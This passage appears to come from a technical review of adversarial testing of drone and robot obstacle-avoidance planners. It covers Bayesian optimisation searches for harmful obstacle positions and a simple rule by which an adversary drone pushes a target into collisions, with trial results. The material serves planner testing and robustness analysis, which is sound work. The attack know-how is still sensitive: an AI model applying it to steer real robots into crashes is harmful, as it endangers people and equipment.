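From 200 pairs of situations and reactions, Li and colleagues inferred a detection radius of 73 centimetres, when the true setting was 65. Their estimate of the goal's position was off by about 8 centimetres, and the goal was about 2.9 metres from the target's starting point. This position error was small enough for their purpose, because they counted the target as having reached the goal or the trap once it was within 22 centimetres.

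The fitted rule had a mean directional accuracy of 0.91, which usually means that the predicted change had the right sign about nine times out of ten. The root mean square error was 160 pixels, or about 17 centimetres, which is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues don't say how long each movement lasted. At top speed the target covers only about 2 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so an error of 17 centimetres would be very large over that interval but modest over several seconds. They also don't report how well a simple rule such as "turn away from the obstacle" would have predicted the same movements, or whether they held back any of the 200 pairs for testing.

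With two other obstacles present, the adversary drove the target into the trap along a path 21% longer than the straight line. In a trial of the strategy with pauses, the adversary succeeded while moving in 44% of the steps. A rough model may be enough because the adversary observes the target at every step and can correct its last mistake. Li and colleagues describe one run of each strategy in detail and give no success rate over repeated runs.

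The trials show that the scheme works on physical robots whose movements vary and whose measured positions contain some error. The trials are a weaker test of what an outsider's robot could learn, because fixed ceiling cameras tracked both robots and the target carried a tracking marker. A robot following the target with its own sensors while moving would have noisier data, and other objects could block its view.

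An adversary can also attack without an explicit model of the target. In *White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots*, Raño and Christensen (2023) used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking robot learns by trial and error which movements lead to a successful attack. The resulting controller reacts to the victim during the encounter, whereas their white-box method models the two robots as one dynamical system and computes the attacker's movements in advance. Both methods found successful attacks against a robot heading for a goal. The black-box method removes the need to choose a measure such as the deviation angle, but the attacker needs a reward to learn from and usually many encounters.

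### Delays and unseen goals

Every method that learns from reactions has to match each reaction to its cause. A reactive planner may respond within 0.1 seconds. A drone that plans four times a second may take up to 0.25 seconds to consider a new obstacle position. Mapping and optimisation then took about another 0.06 seconds in tests by Oleynikova and colleagues. An observer measuring every 0.1 seconds needs up to 0.2 seconds more to see the drone turn. The total delay can reach 0.5 seconds, by which time an adversary moving at one metre a second has travelled 50 centimetres.

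If the adversary pairs the turn with its current position, it may therefore be recording a response to a position half a metre away. In the one-waypoint example, an obstacle on the straight line and one that gives a condition number of 21 are that far apart. Li and colleagues' adversary takes up a position and waits one measuring interval before recording the reaction, which works if the target responds within that interval. In a simulator, the tester can avoid the problem by logging the obstacle position that the planner used in each round.

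Not knowing the target's goal causes a different kind of error. The nominal velocity depends on where the target is going, so if the adversary's guess of the nominal heading is off by 10 degrees, the deviation angle can be off by as much. The adversary can infer the goal from the point where straight tracks cross, which works best when they cross at a wide angle. If the goal is ten metres away and the estimated direction of each track is off by one degree, each line misses the goal by about 17 centimetres. When two such lines cross at 10 degrees, their crossing point can be a metre or more from the goal.

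The typical size of this error falls with the square root of the number of recorded points, so halving it takes four times as many points. Li and colleagues write that the error falls in proportion to the number of points, but their proof gives that rate for the variance. They consider three tracks of 30 points each sufficient for their purpose.

More data doesn't help if the target isn't heading straight for its goal. A robot in a building may steer for a doorway first, and its tracks will then cross at the doorway instead of at the goal. Li and colleagues allow for smooth curves by fitting a polynomial to each track, but this still assumes that the curve leads to the goal. The target also turns to avoid fixed obstacles, not only in response to the adversary. An observer with a complete map, such as the one Vemprala and Kapoor assume, can try to allow for these turns. Without a map, the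 observer may mistake a bend around a pillar for a reaction to itself.

Finally, the same situation may not produce the same reaction every time. Li and colleagues assume that the target's response depends only on the current positions and velocities. They note that modeling a planner that predicts how obstacles will move would also require a record of the adversary's earlier movements, which would mean a larger model and more computation. Randomness is harder to deal with. In its full replanning framework, Loco starts from a path found by a sampling-based planner, so it could pass the same obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next. A model fitted to signed changes of heading might average 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right and predict that the robot will fly straight. The deviation angle has no sign, so it would be 30 degrees in both runs, but the adversary could not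 use it to predict which way the target will go.

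## Modelling the planner and searching with Bayesian optimisation

Once each trial produces a number, such as the deviation angle, the number of solver iterations or the smallest clearance, a tester can find harmful obstacle positions by searching for the configuration with the highest score. (For clearance, the tester reverses the sign.) If a trial takes a few milliseconds, the tester can try thousands of configurations. But a simulated flight can take minutes, and someone has to reset the scene after each trial with a real robot. Bayesian optimisation suits such slow or laborious trials. It fits a surrogate model to the results so far, uses the model to pick the next configuration, runs the trial and adds the result to the data.

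### The loop

The tester first describes a configuration with a few numbers, which are the model's inputs. For one obstacle in the plane, its distance ahead of the robot and its offset to the side are enough. Vemprala and Kapoor use spherical coordinates centred on the target. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) uses ten numbers to describe two box-shaped obstacles in a drone's way: a width, a height, two centre coordinates and a rotation for each box.

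Coordinates relative to the robot let a result from one part of the map inform predictions for another, but they leave out everything else on the map. The model makes the same prediction for an adversary one metre ahead of the target whether they are in open space or beside a pillar, although the planner may react quite differently.

The next step is to run the first trials at random or evenly spread configurations. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) recommend about four more trials than there are inputs, so six for a single obstacle in the plane, which has two inputs. They offer this as a starting point, based mainly on tests with synthetic functions. They also recommend rescaling each input to the range 0 to 1, and the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

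From then on the tester repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all the results so far.
2. Score the untried configurations with an acquisition function, which needs only the model's predictions.
3. Run the planner on the configuration with the highest acquisition score.
4. Add the result to the data.

The search usually ends after a fixed number of trials. If the results are noisy, the highest observed score may be due to luck. Stenger and colleagues therefore choose the configuration with the best value predicted by the model, among those already tried. A tester would take the configuration with the highest predicted difficulty and run it several more times.

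All of this assumes query access. If an adversary can only follow and observe the target, the target often moves on before the adversary can reach the position the acquisition function picks.

### What the Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process gives two numbers for each untried configuration: a predicted score and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. Both depend on a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the scores of two configurations go together. The radial basis function kernel, which Vemprala and Kapoor used, is

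k(a, a′) = σ_f² exp( −‖a − a′‖² / (2ℓ²) ).

Here a and a′ are two configurations and ‖a − a′‖ is the distance between them. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between their scores falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.14 at 2ℓ. The signal variance σ_f² describes how much the score varies across configurations.

After n trials with scores y = (y₁, …, yₙ), the predicted mean μ(a) and variance σ²(a) at a new configuration a are

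μ(a) = m + k(a)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ (y − m),

σ²(a) = σ_f² − k(a)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(a).

The number m is the score expected before any trial, and the formula subtracts it from every entry of y. The column k(a) holds the kernel values between a and each of the n trials, and the superscript T turns it into a row. K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between the trials themselves, I is the identity matrix, and σ_n² is the variance of the measurement noise. The predicted mean is m plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed scores and m, with trials close to a usually weighted most heavily.

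Suppose a tester expects a deviation of 0.20 radians with a standard deviation of 0.30 radians, and assumes measurement noise of 0.05 radians and a length scale of half a metre. The first trial gives a deviation of 0.60 radians.

| Distance from the trial | Predicted deviation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.59 rad | 0.05 rad |
| 0.25 m | 0.54 rad | 0.15 rad |
| 0.5 m | 0.44 rad | 0.24 rad |
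| 1 m | 0.25 rad | 0.30 rad |

A metre away, the trial has almost no influence, and the prediction is nearly back to where it started.

The variance formula doesn't contain the scores y, so with the settings σ_f, ℓ and σ_n fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the trials took place. A surprising score doesn't increase the model's uncertainty at nearby points. The scores can affect the uncertainty only through the settings, which testers usually choose to make the observed scores most probable. With few trials, this can give absurd values, such as almost no noise, so Stenger and colleagues recommend adding rough prior ranges to keep the settings plausible.

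### Choosing the next trial

The acquisition function has to balance testing configurations where the model predicts the planner will perform badly against testing those where the prediction is uncertain. Three common rules do this differently. In each, y⁺ is the highest score so far.

Probability of improvement is the chance that the next trial's result exceeds y⁺. It equals Φ(z), where z = (μ(a) − y⁺)/σ(a) and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

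Expected improvement also counts by how much the trial would beat y⁺. It averages the gain over everything the model considers possible, with any result below y⁺ counting as zero:

EI(a) = (μ(a) − y⁺) Φ(z) + σ(a) φ(z).

Here φ is the standard normal density. The first term rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty.

An upper confidence bound adds a chosen number of standard deviations to the prediction, for example μ(a) + 2σ(a).

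Suppose the largest deviation so far is 0.60 radians. At candidate A the model predicts 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and at candidate B it predicts 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.30. A is probably close to an earlier trial, while B is in a part of the space that the tester has hardly explored.

| Rule | A | B | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 0.84 | 0.25 | A |
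| Expected improvement | 0.022 rad | 0.045 rad | B |
| Upper confidence bound, two standard deviations | 0.66 rad | 1.00 rad | B |

A will very likely beat the record, but only slightly. Its chance of exceeding 0.70 radians is about 1 in 30,000, compared with 16% for B. Probability of improvement ignores the size of the gain, so with y⁺ as its target it tends to keep the search close to the best position found so far. It makes more sense when a tester needs just one failure and replaces y⁺ with a fixed target, the score at which the planner fails. The rule then gives the chance that the next trial causes a failure.

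Expected improvement suits a tester who wants to find the worst configuration and has few trials left. An upper confidence bound has much the same purpose, but includes a parameter that sets how much to explore. In this example, it ranks B first only if it adds more than 0.79 standard deviations to the predicted mean. Stenger and colleagues warn that this parameter matters a good deal, and that values with convergence proofs can lead to too much exploration in practice.

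They also caution that the standard formula for expected improvement assumes noise-free scores. With noise, y⁺ may be an overestimate, which makes every other configuration look less promising than it is. For noisy problems with few inputs, they suggest max-value entropy search, which picks the trial expected to reveal the most about the maximum score. There is little evidence for favouring any one rule. In the benchmark they cite, with ten simulated controllers, expected improvement and max-value entropy search did about equally well, and the confidence bound did slightly worse.

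None of these rules keeps the search away from infeasible tasks. One remedy from the literature on constraints is to fit a second model for the probability that a configuration is feasible and multiply the expected improvement by it. If a safe path exists at A with a probability of 90% and at B with 30%, the products are 0.020 and 0.014, so A now ranks above B. To get data for the second model, the tester has to find out whether a safe path exists in every trial, perhaps with a slow reference planner.

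### Mapping the whole failure region

A developer repairing a planner often needs to know every obstacle position that makes it fail, and especially where the failure region ends. A rule for finding the maximum is poorly suited to this because, after finding a bad position, it keeps searching for a worse one, even if the tester counts both as failures.

A level-set rule looks for the boundary instead. Let T be the score above which the tester counts a trial as a failure. A common version, the straddle rule, picks the configuration with the highest value of

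c σ(a) − |μ(a) − T|,

where c is a constant. The score is high where the model is uncertain and its prediction lies close to T, which is where a trial tells the tester most about the side of the boundary on which a configuration falls.

If T = 0.50 radians and a third candidate, C, has a predicted deviation of 0.80 radians and a standard deviation of 0.15, all three rules for finding the maximum choose C. Its expected improvement is 0.21 radians, more than four times that of B. But C already has a 98% chance of exceeding the threshold under the model, so a trial there would hardly change the map. With c = 1.96, the straddle scores are 0.49 for B, −0.01 for C and −0.08 for A, so the next trial goes to B, which has a 37% chance of being a failure.

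The same intervals can classify configurations without running a trial. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes methods that form each interval from the predicted mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, 1.96 in one variant. A configuration counts as a failure if its whole interval lies above T, and as safe if the whole interval lies below T. In the example, A and C count as failures, while B remains undecided.

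*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies the straddle rule to trials that end only in pass or fail. It fits a Gaussian process to the outcomes, coded as 0 or 1, treats a prediction of 0.5 as the boundary, and picks some trials at random so that the search doesn't get stuck on one stretch of the boundary. It then encloses the failures in a single convex shape, which can also include safe configurations. For example, if a planner fails with an obstacle on the left or on the right but succeeds with one in the middle, the shape also covers the middle. The paper suggests using a separate shape for each cluster when failures are scattered.

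Other methods search for varied failures without a Gaussian process. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2018) trains a generative network to produce many different environments in which an agent fails, and *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses an evolutionary search that keeps an archive of distinct failures.

A tester who can query the planner can map its actual failures by setting the threshold on clearance or computing time instead of the deviation angle.

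### What Vemprala and Kapoor searched

Vemprala and Kapoor fitted their Gaussian process to the turns recorded in the random-obstacle trials. This gave a map of expected deviation around the target, with hotspots where an adversary should cause the largest turns. They then searched the map by Bayesian optimisation, with expected improvement as the acquisition function, to compute a position for the adversary.

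They used Bayesian optimisation only in initial tests. In the experiments behind their published failure rates, they replaced it with a simple positioning rule that required less computation. They report that the two methods gave strongly correlated positions and had a similar effect on the target's solver, and they call the methods interchangeable. However, they support this with only a few examples, so the failure rates measure how well the rule worked and show only indirectly what Bayesian optimisation would have achieved.

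In the full Bayesian optimisation loop, each proposed position is tried on the planner, and the result corrects the model where it was wrong. Without this correction, a search over a fixed model returns the model's own peak, even if that peak comes from a single odd measurement. Vemprala and Kapoor report no experiment in which the adversary built its model during an encounter. They also don't give the model's length scale or the number of trials used to fit it, so a reader can't judge how much detail the model could contain.

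### Earlier use against controllers and image classifiers

Bayesian optimisation is much older than its use in attacks. Stenger and colleagues trace probability of improvement to Kushner in 1964 and expected improvement to Močkus in 1974. The first use on robot hardware that they found was in 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues tuned a robot's gait. Since then, engineers have mostly used the method to make robots work better. Stenger and colleagues review 110 studies that tuned robots or controllers on real hardware, and all but one used a Gaussian process. A test for failures runs the same loop, but it varies the surroundings instead of the controller and looks for the worst result instead of the best.

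Attacks on image classifiers use Bayesian optimisation to find a harmful change to an image with few queries. An image has thousands of pixels, so the attacks usually search over a coarse pattern of changes and enlarge it to full size.

In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018), Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, including Kapoor, applied the method to robot controllers in simulation two years before Kapoor's work with Vemprala. Their search varies conditions such as the starting position, the goal or the sensor readings, and computes a safety score for each run, which is positive if the run met the safety requirement and negative if it did not. The search picks the conditions with the lowest lower confidence bound, whereas the search described above picks those with the highest upper bound.

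A safety requirement often has several parts. For example, a run may count as safe only if the robot keeps its distance and stays within its speed limit. The run's score is then the smaller of two numbers, one for each part. Even if both numbers vary smoothly with the test conditions, the score has a kink wherever they cross. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each number and combine the bounds afterwards. They argue that an earlier method for testing control systems, by Deshmukh and colleagues, was slow or missed failures because it ignored such kinks.

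They show the difference on a small mathematical problem, finding the lowest point of the larger of sin w and cos w. With a separate model for each curve, the search settled on the right answer after about five trials in all 15 repetitions. With one model for the combined curve, it took more than 35 trials, and in five repetitions it never found the answer.

Results were more mixed for a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. Ghosh and colleagues varied five conditions and repeated a run of 200 trials ten times. With one of two learned controllers, the search with a single model found fewer failures than random sampling did, but its worst failure was more severe, with an average score of −0.39 against −0.04. The search with separate models found far more failures than either, and its worst failure had an average score of −0.54. Two searches can therefore rank differently by number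 of failures and by severity of the worst failure, so a tester should decide beforehand which measure matters.

Their method can also show that the controller meets the requirement, with a probability the tester chooses in advance, if the lower bound stays above zero for every possible set of conditions. The proof assumes that each quantity is smooth in the sense the kernel requires, and that the tester knows a limit on how sharply it can vary. Neither assumption is safe for a planner that may suddenly switch from one side of an obstacle to the other.

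### Robot tests from 2026

Two tests from 2026 keep a surrogate model but change other parts of the Bayesian optimisation loop. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested π₀, a learned policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They wanted to predict its performance across all test conditions, so their acquisition functions pick the most informative trials rather than those where the policy is likely to perform worst.

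They gave the arm three tasks, such as picking up a block, and varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They first ran all 2,331 combinations on the real robot, which took about a minute each, or roughly 39 hours in total. Then they replayed the search offline. Each simulated test was limited to 100 trials, the first 30 of them random. The guided tests typically matched random testing's best prediction error with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

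At a minute a trial, that saves 20 to 40 minutes per task. The saving would matter more where a trial takes an hour or damages equipment. Liao and colleagues compared several combinations. The best one used an ensemble of neural networks trained from different starting points, rather than a Gaussian process, and picked the trials on which the networks disagreed most. Random testing was also competitive, perhaps because choosing trials carefully helps little when there are only three factors.

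Shrinah and colleagues tested PX4-Avoidance, an obstacle-avoidance system for drones, in simulation. They trained a neural network on 2,716 simulated flights past two random boxes to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle. They then used the network to screen large batches of random arrangements, first for small predicted clearances and then for variety, and simulated only those selected. They never refitted the network, so this is surrogate-assisted testing rather than Bayesian optimisation.

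A test counted as critical if the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box. Of 900 simulated flights on three missions, 375 (42%) were critical, compared with about 10% of the random flights in the training data. The training flights used a different, simpler mission, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Including the 2,716 training flights, it took 3,616 simulations to find the 375 critical tests, a rate of about 10%, so the network saves simulations over random testing only if testers reuse it many times.

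A critical test in this sense isn't necessarily a planner failure, since a drone that passes a box at 1.4 metres has avoided it. But 73 of the 900 flights ran past the 500-second time limit and aren't included in the 42% rate. Some of these may have been planner failures of the late kind.

Shrinah and colleagues also measured how well their results repeat. They submitted only tests that had been critical in a first simulation. They then took a random sample of 60 of these tests and simulated each one three more times. The average clearance was below 1.5 metres for 53 of them. The other seven were not critical on average, even though the simulator used identical obstacles each time.

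### Abrupt jumps

The radial basis function kernel assumes that a small shift of an obstacle changes the score only a little. Planners often break this assumption. If an obstacle gradually closes a gap, the trajectory passes through the gap until the gap becomes too narrow, then switches to a long detour. The deviation may jump from 0.1 to 0.6 radians while the obstacle moves five centimetres.

With the settings from the single-trial example, the difference between two scores measured five centimetres apart should have a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians, so a jump of 0.5 radians is more than six standard deviations. When the tester refits the settings to accommodate the jump, either the length scale can shrink or the noise can grow. If the length scale shrinks, each trial informs only a small area, and the search needs many more trials. If the noise grows, the model smooths the jump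 into a gentle slope and puts the boundary in the wrong place.

The separate models of Ghosh and colleagues handle kinks, where the score's slope changes abruptly but its value doesn't jump. They don't remove the jumps that occur when the trajectory switches to the other side of an obstacle, because the clearance to every obstacle can change at once. The level-set methods in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* also require a continuous score.

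A tester can reduce the problem by using the smallest clearance as the score, since it usually changes more steadily than a yes-or-no collision result. A Matérn kernel, which assumes less smoothness than the radial basis function, may also help, though no kernel was clearly best in the comparisons that Stenger and colleagues cite for controller tuning. If the planner has two distinct routes, the tester can fit separate models to the trials in which it went left and those in which it went right.

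Some planners produce many small jumps in the score, because a tiny shift of an obstacle leads the solver to a slightly different local minimum. The scores then look noisy even though the planner always gives the same answer for the same obstacle position. Stenger and colleagues call this deterministic noise. An acquisition function that proposes the same position again to average out the noise wastes a trial, because the result will be identical.

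### Many obstacles

Each obstacle adds at least two inputs, so the number of possible configurations grows very quickly. With ten possible values per input, one obstacle in the plane has 100 positions, while two boxes described by ten inputs in total have ten billion arrangements. Adding inputs also weakens the kernel's correlation between configurations. If every input runs from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.3, two configurations at a typical random distance have a correlation of about 0.16 with two inputs. With ten inputs it is about 0.0001, so the result of one trial is practically useless for predicting another. Restoring the correlation to 0.16 would require a length scale of 0.67, which is reasonable only if the planner's response changes gradually with each input.

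*ROBOGATE* (2026), a test of robot policies, leaves Gaussian processes to future work and notes that they would need approximations with eight or more inputs. But the number of inputs alone doesn't determine how well the search works. Ghosh and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to stop before an obstacle while its sensor gave 100 slightly wrong readings, each an input. In 250 trials, their search found a worst case in which the car overran the obstacle's position by 1.4 centimetres on average, compared with 0.7 for random sampling. Compressing the 100 inputs into fewer made the search worse. The readings probably add up to a smooth overall effect on the car, whereas two obstacles can together close a gap that neither would close alone.

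Identical obstacles cause further waste. If two identical boxes swap places, the scene stays the same but the list of inputs changes, so an ordinary kernel treats the two lists as different configurations. Always listing the box nearest to the start first largely avoids this.

### A planner that changes

A surrogate model describes the planner as it was during the trials. If a software update or a new weight on the collision term changes the planner, old results may mislead the search. Even an unchanged planner reacts differently when the robot arrives faster or from another direction. The tester can add speed and heading to the model's inputs, but each added input enlarges the search space.

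The drone test by Shrinah and colleagues gives an idea of how much accuracy a model can lose on missions it was not trained on. They trained their network on a single straight flight path, and shifted and rotated the obstacles of other missions to match it. The root-mean-square error was 0.50 metres on new random obstacle arrangements for the original path, and 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 metres on the three other missions. The last figure is close to the 1.5-metre limit for a critical test.

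They attribute this to the shape of the missions. The mission with the smallest error crosses the obstacle area once, like the training path, while the other two cross it two and three times and can meet the same box again. Selection may have added to the errors. The 0.50-metre figure comes from random arrangements, but the others come from arrangements chosen because the network predicted a small clearance, which favours predictions that happen to be too low. The same effect occurs in any search that follows a model's most extreme predictions, so there is good reason to run every promising configuration on the planner itself.

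### The cost of refitting

Fitting a Gaussian process requires solving a system of equations with one row per trial, and the work grows with the cube of the number of trials. Solving it once takes about 3 million arithmetic operations for 200 trials and about 3 billion for 2,000. A processor that performs 10 billion operations a second takes about 0.3 milliseconds for 200 trials and 0.3 seconds for 2,000. Finding good settings for the Gaussian process may require solving such a system a hundred times, which takes about 30 milliseconds for 200 trials and half a minute for 2,000. Some of the studies reviewed by Stenger and colleagues avoid most of this work by refitting the settings only every tenth trial.

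Even half a minute of modelling is reasonable when a simulated flight takes several minutes, but it is excessive when the planner solves a problem in 19 milliseconds. Such a planner can solve 10,000 problems in just over three minutes, enough to try one obstacle at every point of a 100-by-100 grid without any model.

During an encounter, the adversary has to finish its search within the target's planning interval. Vemprala and Kapoor judge Bayesian optimisation too computationally demanding for this, though they give no timings. If the target is a drone that replans four times a second, the adversary has 250 milliseconds. With 200 observations, a fast computer could probably refit the model and score several thousand positions in that time, but a small computer on board another drone might not be able to.

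Data limits this approach more than computation does. If the planner produces four plans a second, a 45-second flight yields 180 observations, each with the target in a different place among different obstacles. The target may reach its goal before the model is accurate enough to be useful.

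## The simple positioning rule and what it did to two drone planners

Vemprala and Kapoor replaced Bayesian optimisation with a positioning rule that takes a few arithmetic operations to compute, so an adversary can apply it every time the target replans.

### The formula

The formula gives the direction in which the adversary should place itself, as seen from the target:

θ_a = θ_r + 0.5 Δt (dθ_r/dt).

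Here θ_r is the target's current heading, Δt is the time between two plans, and dθ_r/dt is the target's turning rate, which the adversary estimates from recent positions. In the earlier example, three positions gave a heading of 0.10 radians and a turning rate of 1 radian per second. With 0.1 seconds between plans, the adversary's direction is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.15 radians, or 8.6 degrees.

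The adversary therefore stands almost straight ahead of the target, shifted 0.05 radians in the direction the target is turning, or ten centimetres at a distance of two metres. If the target keeps turning at the same rate, its heading will pass the adversary and reach 0.20 radians by the next plan. If the target flies straight, the turning rate is zero and the adversary stands directly in front of it. As the example of the round obstacle on the straight line showed, a gradient-based solver can then have no gradient towards either side. The formula doesn't set the distance between the robots, which Vemprala and Kapoor limit separately.

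Vemprala and Kapoor assumed a turning rate between −π/2 and π/2, and chose the factor 0.5 empirically so that the formula's directions covered the same range as those from Bayesian optimisation. They don't give the planning interval or the unit of time, which greatly affect where the adversary can be. If the turning limit applies to each planning step, the adversary can be up to 45 degrees off the target's heading. If it applies to each second and the target replans every 0.1 seconds, the adversary can be at most 4.5 degrees off, which is nearly straight ahead.

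The formula also needs accurate tracking. The error in θ_a is about 2.5 σ/L, where σ is the position error and L is the distance the target covers between measurements. In the example, L is ten centimetres, so a position error of one millimetre gives an error of about 0.025 radians, half the intended shift. With a position error of one centimetre, the error is five times the intended shift, and the adversary has only about a 58% chance of being on the intended side. This problem didn't arise in the simulation because the adversary knew the target's exact state.

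### Closing the side the target turns to

Vemprala and Kapoor assume a target turns because it is avoiding something. If it swerves left, the obstacle is probably on its right and the free space on its left. The adversary then moves to the target's left, so the trajectory has an obstacle on each side.

The trajectory with one free waypoint shows how this can make the planner's problem harder. As before, an obstacle's penalty has a weight of 5 and a reach of one metre. An obstacle centred 96 centimetres to the right of the midpoint pushes the waypoint 3.6 centimetres to the left and gives a condition number of 11. If the adversary, with the same penalty, then stands 96 centimetres to the left of the midpoint, the two pushes cancel and the waypoint returns to the midpoint, but the condition number rises to 126. The two penalties raise the curvature across the gap to 21. They also lower the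 curvature along the gap to 0.17, because moving the waypoint forward or back takes it away from both obstacles, and the drop in their penalties nearly cancels the rise in the smoothness term.

The example supports the idea of closing the open side, but it conflicts with Vemprala and Kapoor's description of the formula as an approximation to a search for the largest deviation angle. Here the adversary makes the condition number eleven times as high while reducing the deviation to zero, so a search for large angles would reject this harmful position.

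A target also turns back toward its course after passing an obstacle. The formula treats this turn as another swerve, so the adversary moves to the side where the goal lies. That assumption is wrong here, but it may help the attack because the adversary then hinders the target's return.

*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a drone test generator that uses a similar idea with fixed obstacles. The first obstacle stands in the drone's way and makes it turn aside. The second is at right angles to the first and confines the drone when it turns back towards its goal. The generator keeps the second obstacle far enough away to leave the planner a feasible path. A moving adversary would have to do this at every step.

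### The trials

Vemprala and Kapoor attacked the open-source versions of Loco and Fast. Loco used the solver BFGS, while Fast used either L-BFGS, which saves memory by estimating the curvature from only the last few steps, or SLSQP, which solves a series of simpler quadratic problems. They ran each combination of planner and solver with its default weights and again with a higher weight on the collision term. They call the second setting conservative but don't say how much they raised the weight.

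There were two maps, one with sparse obstacles and one with dense obstacles. The target started at a random point on one edge and had to reach the opposite side, while the adversary started at a random place. At each step the target replanned and moved along the new trajectory, and then the adversary moved towards its next position as far as its speed limit allowed. A simple repulsion kept the adversary away from the obstacles, and a safety radius kept it away from the target.

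A trial could end with the target reaching its goal, hitting an obstacle on the map or hitting the adversary. These are the results for the dense map, with 100 trials per setting:

| Planner and solver | Weights | Success, no adversary | Hit map, no adversary | Success, with adversary | Hit map, with adversary | Hit adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 2% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
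| Loco, BFGS | Conservative | 99% | 1% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 16% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Conservative | 100% | 0% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 12% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Conservative | 100% | 0% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

With default weights, the adversary reduced success to between 10% and 16%. The higher collision weight helped, but the target still failed in 47% to 56% of the trials. (Vemprala and Kapoor round this to 40–50% in their text, which is a little lower than in their table.) Fast was already failing in 12% to 16% of the default trials without an adversary, so the attack didn't cause all of its failures.

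With 100 trials, each rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the drop in every row is far too large to be chance. But equally vulnerable planners could easily produce the difference between Loco's 10% and the 16% for Fast with SLSQP, or between the 53% and 44% in the conservative setting. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these solvers over another.

Across all six settings, the target failed in 414 of the 600 trials with an adversary. The adversary caused nearly all of these failures by making the target hit something in the map (397 trials) rather than by colliding with the target itself (17 trials).

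### More iterations

On the sparse map, the target rarely collided with the map because it had plenty of open space. But the solver needed more iterations when the adversary was present, for both planners and with both default and conservative weights. The average number of iterations per trial and the highest number during a trial, each averaged over 100 trials, both increased. Both also rose on the dense map. Vemprala and Kapoor present these counts only as charts.

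They also examined sample trials, taking the highest iteration count without an adversary as the limit. With the adversary present, Loco exceeded this limit in 40% of its replanning steps and Fast in 30%. If a drone only had time for that many iterations, it would have lacked a finished plan in roughly a third of its replanning steps. But these percentages come from one trial per planner.

As with the condition numbers, part of the increase may come just from having an extra obstacle nearby. Vemprala and Kapoor report collisions for a test in which the other robot moved at random, but not how many iterations the planners needed.

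### Distance, random movement and deliberate collisions

In the test with random movement, the other robot flew through the dense map in a randomly chosen straight line, and the target reached its goal in 90 of 100 trials. Vemprala and Kapoor don't say which planner or weights they used, so it isn't clear which row of the table to compare this with. The comparison is still convincing because the highest success rate under attack in any row is 53%, and the gap of 37 percentage points is more than six standard errors.

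The test doesn't show why the formula works better. A robot on a random straight line may spend most of the trial nowhere near the target, whereas the adversary keeps returning to the target's path. A fairer control would stay directly in front of the target and ignore its turns, which means setting the factor of 0.5 to zero. If that robot caused as many collisions, the formula's turning term would be unnecessary. Another control could keep the same distance from the target but pick a side at random.

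Vemprala and Kapoor's distance test partly addresses this. They set different limits on how near the adversary could come to the target, and the effect on the average and highest iteration counts stayed about the same. This is plausible because the planner takes the whole trajectory into account, and an obstacle several metres ahead of the robot may still lie on the path being planned. The test suggests that an adversary can slow the solver from a distance, though it used only ten random trials. It measured only iterations, so it doesn't show whether the adversary can cause as many collisions from there.

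When Vemprala and Kapoor dropped the safety radius on the dense map, the target succeeded in only 2 of 100 trials. It hit the adversary in 77 and obstacles in the map in 21. They consider this attack undesirable because it destroys the adversary. This result also reveals the least about the planner, because an adversary that is allowed to crash can leave the target with no safe path.

### The missing comparison with Bayesian optimisation

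Vemprala and Kapoor list a black-box attack based on Bayesian optimisation among their main contributions, but their evidence that the formula can stand in for it is thin. They show the solver behaving similarly under the two methods in only one trial. They also report a correlation between the X and Y coordinates of the positions the two methods choose, but if these are map coordinates, they will agree closely just because both adversaries follow the same target. For example, if the target crosses a map 20 metres wide and two adversaries each stay about a metre from it but choose their sides independently, the correlation between their coordinates along the direction of flight would still be above 0.95. Comparing each adversary's direction from the target, measured relative to the target's heading, would be a much harder test because it would show whether the two methods choose the same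 side.

Bayesian optimisation might cause more collisions than the formula, or fewer. A tester could find out by running both against the same planner from the same starting positions and counting the collisions. This is possible in a simulator even if the search is slow, because the simulation can pause while the adversary computes.

The formula worked without detailed knowledge of how either planner reacts. The adversary doesn't fit a surrogate model or collect trials in advance, and none of its settings depend on the planner. It responds to the last few positions in the same way whether it faces Loco or Fast.

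### Why the target hit the map

Vemprala and Kapoor say the collisions happen because the adversary and the complex map together create a hard optimisation problem, and the solver often ends in a local minimum whose trajectory runs through an obstacle. The high condition numbers they recorded for Loco fit this account, but a simpler explanation is that the adversary takes up free space and crowds the target towards the obstacles, and the target, which flies at constant speed, can't stop to let the adversary pass.

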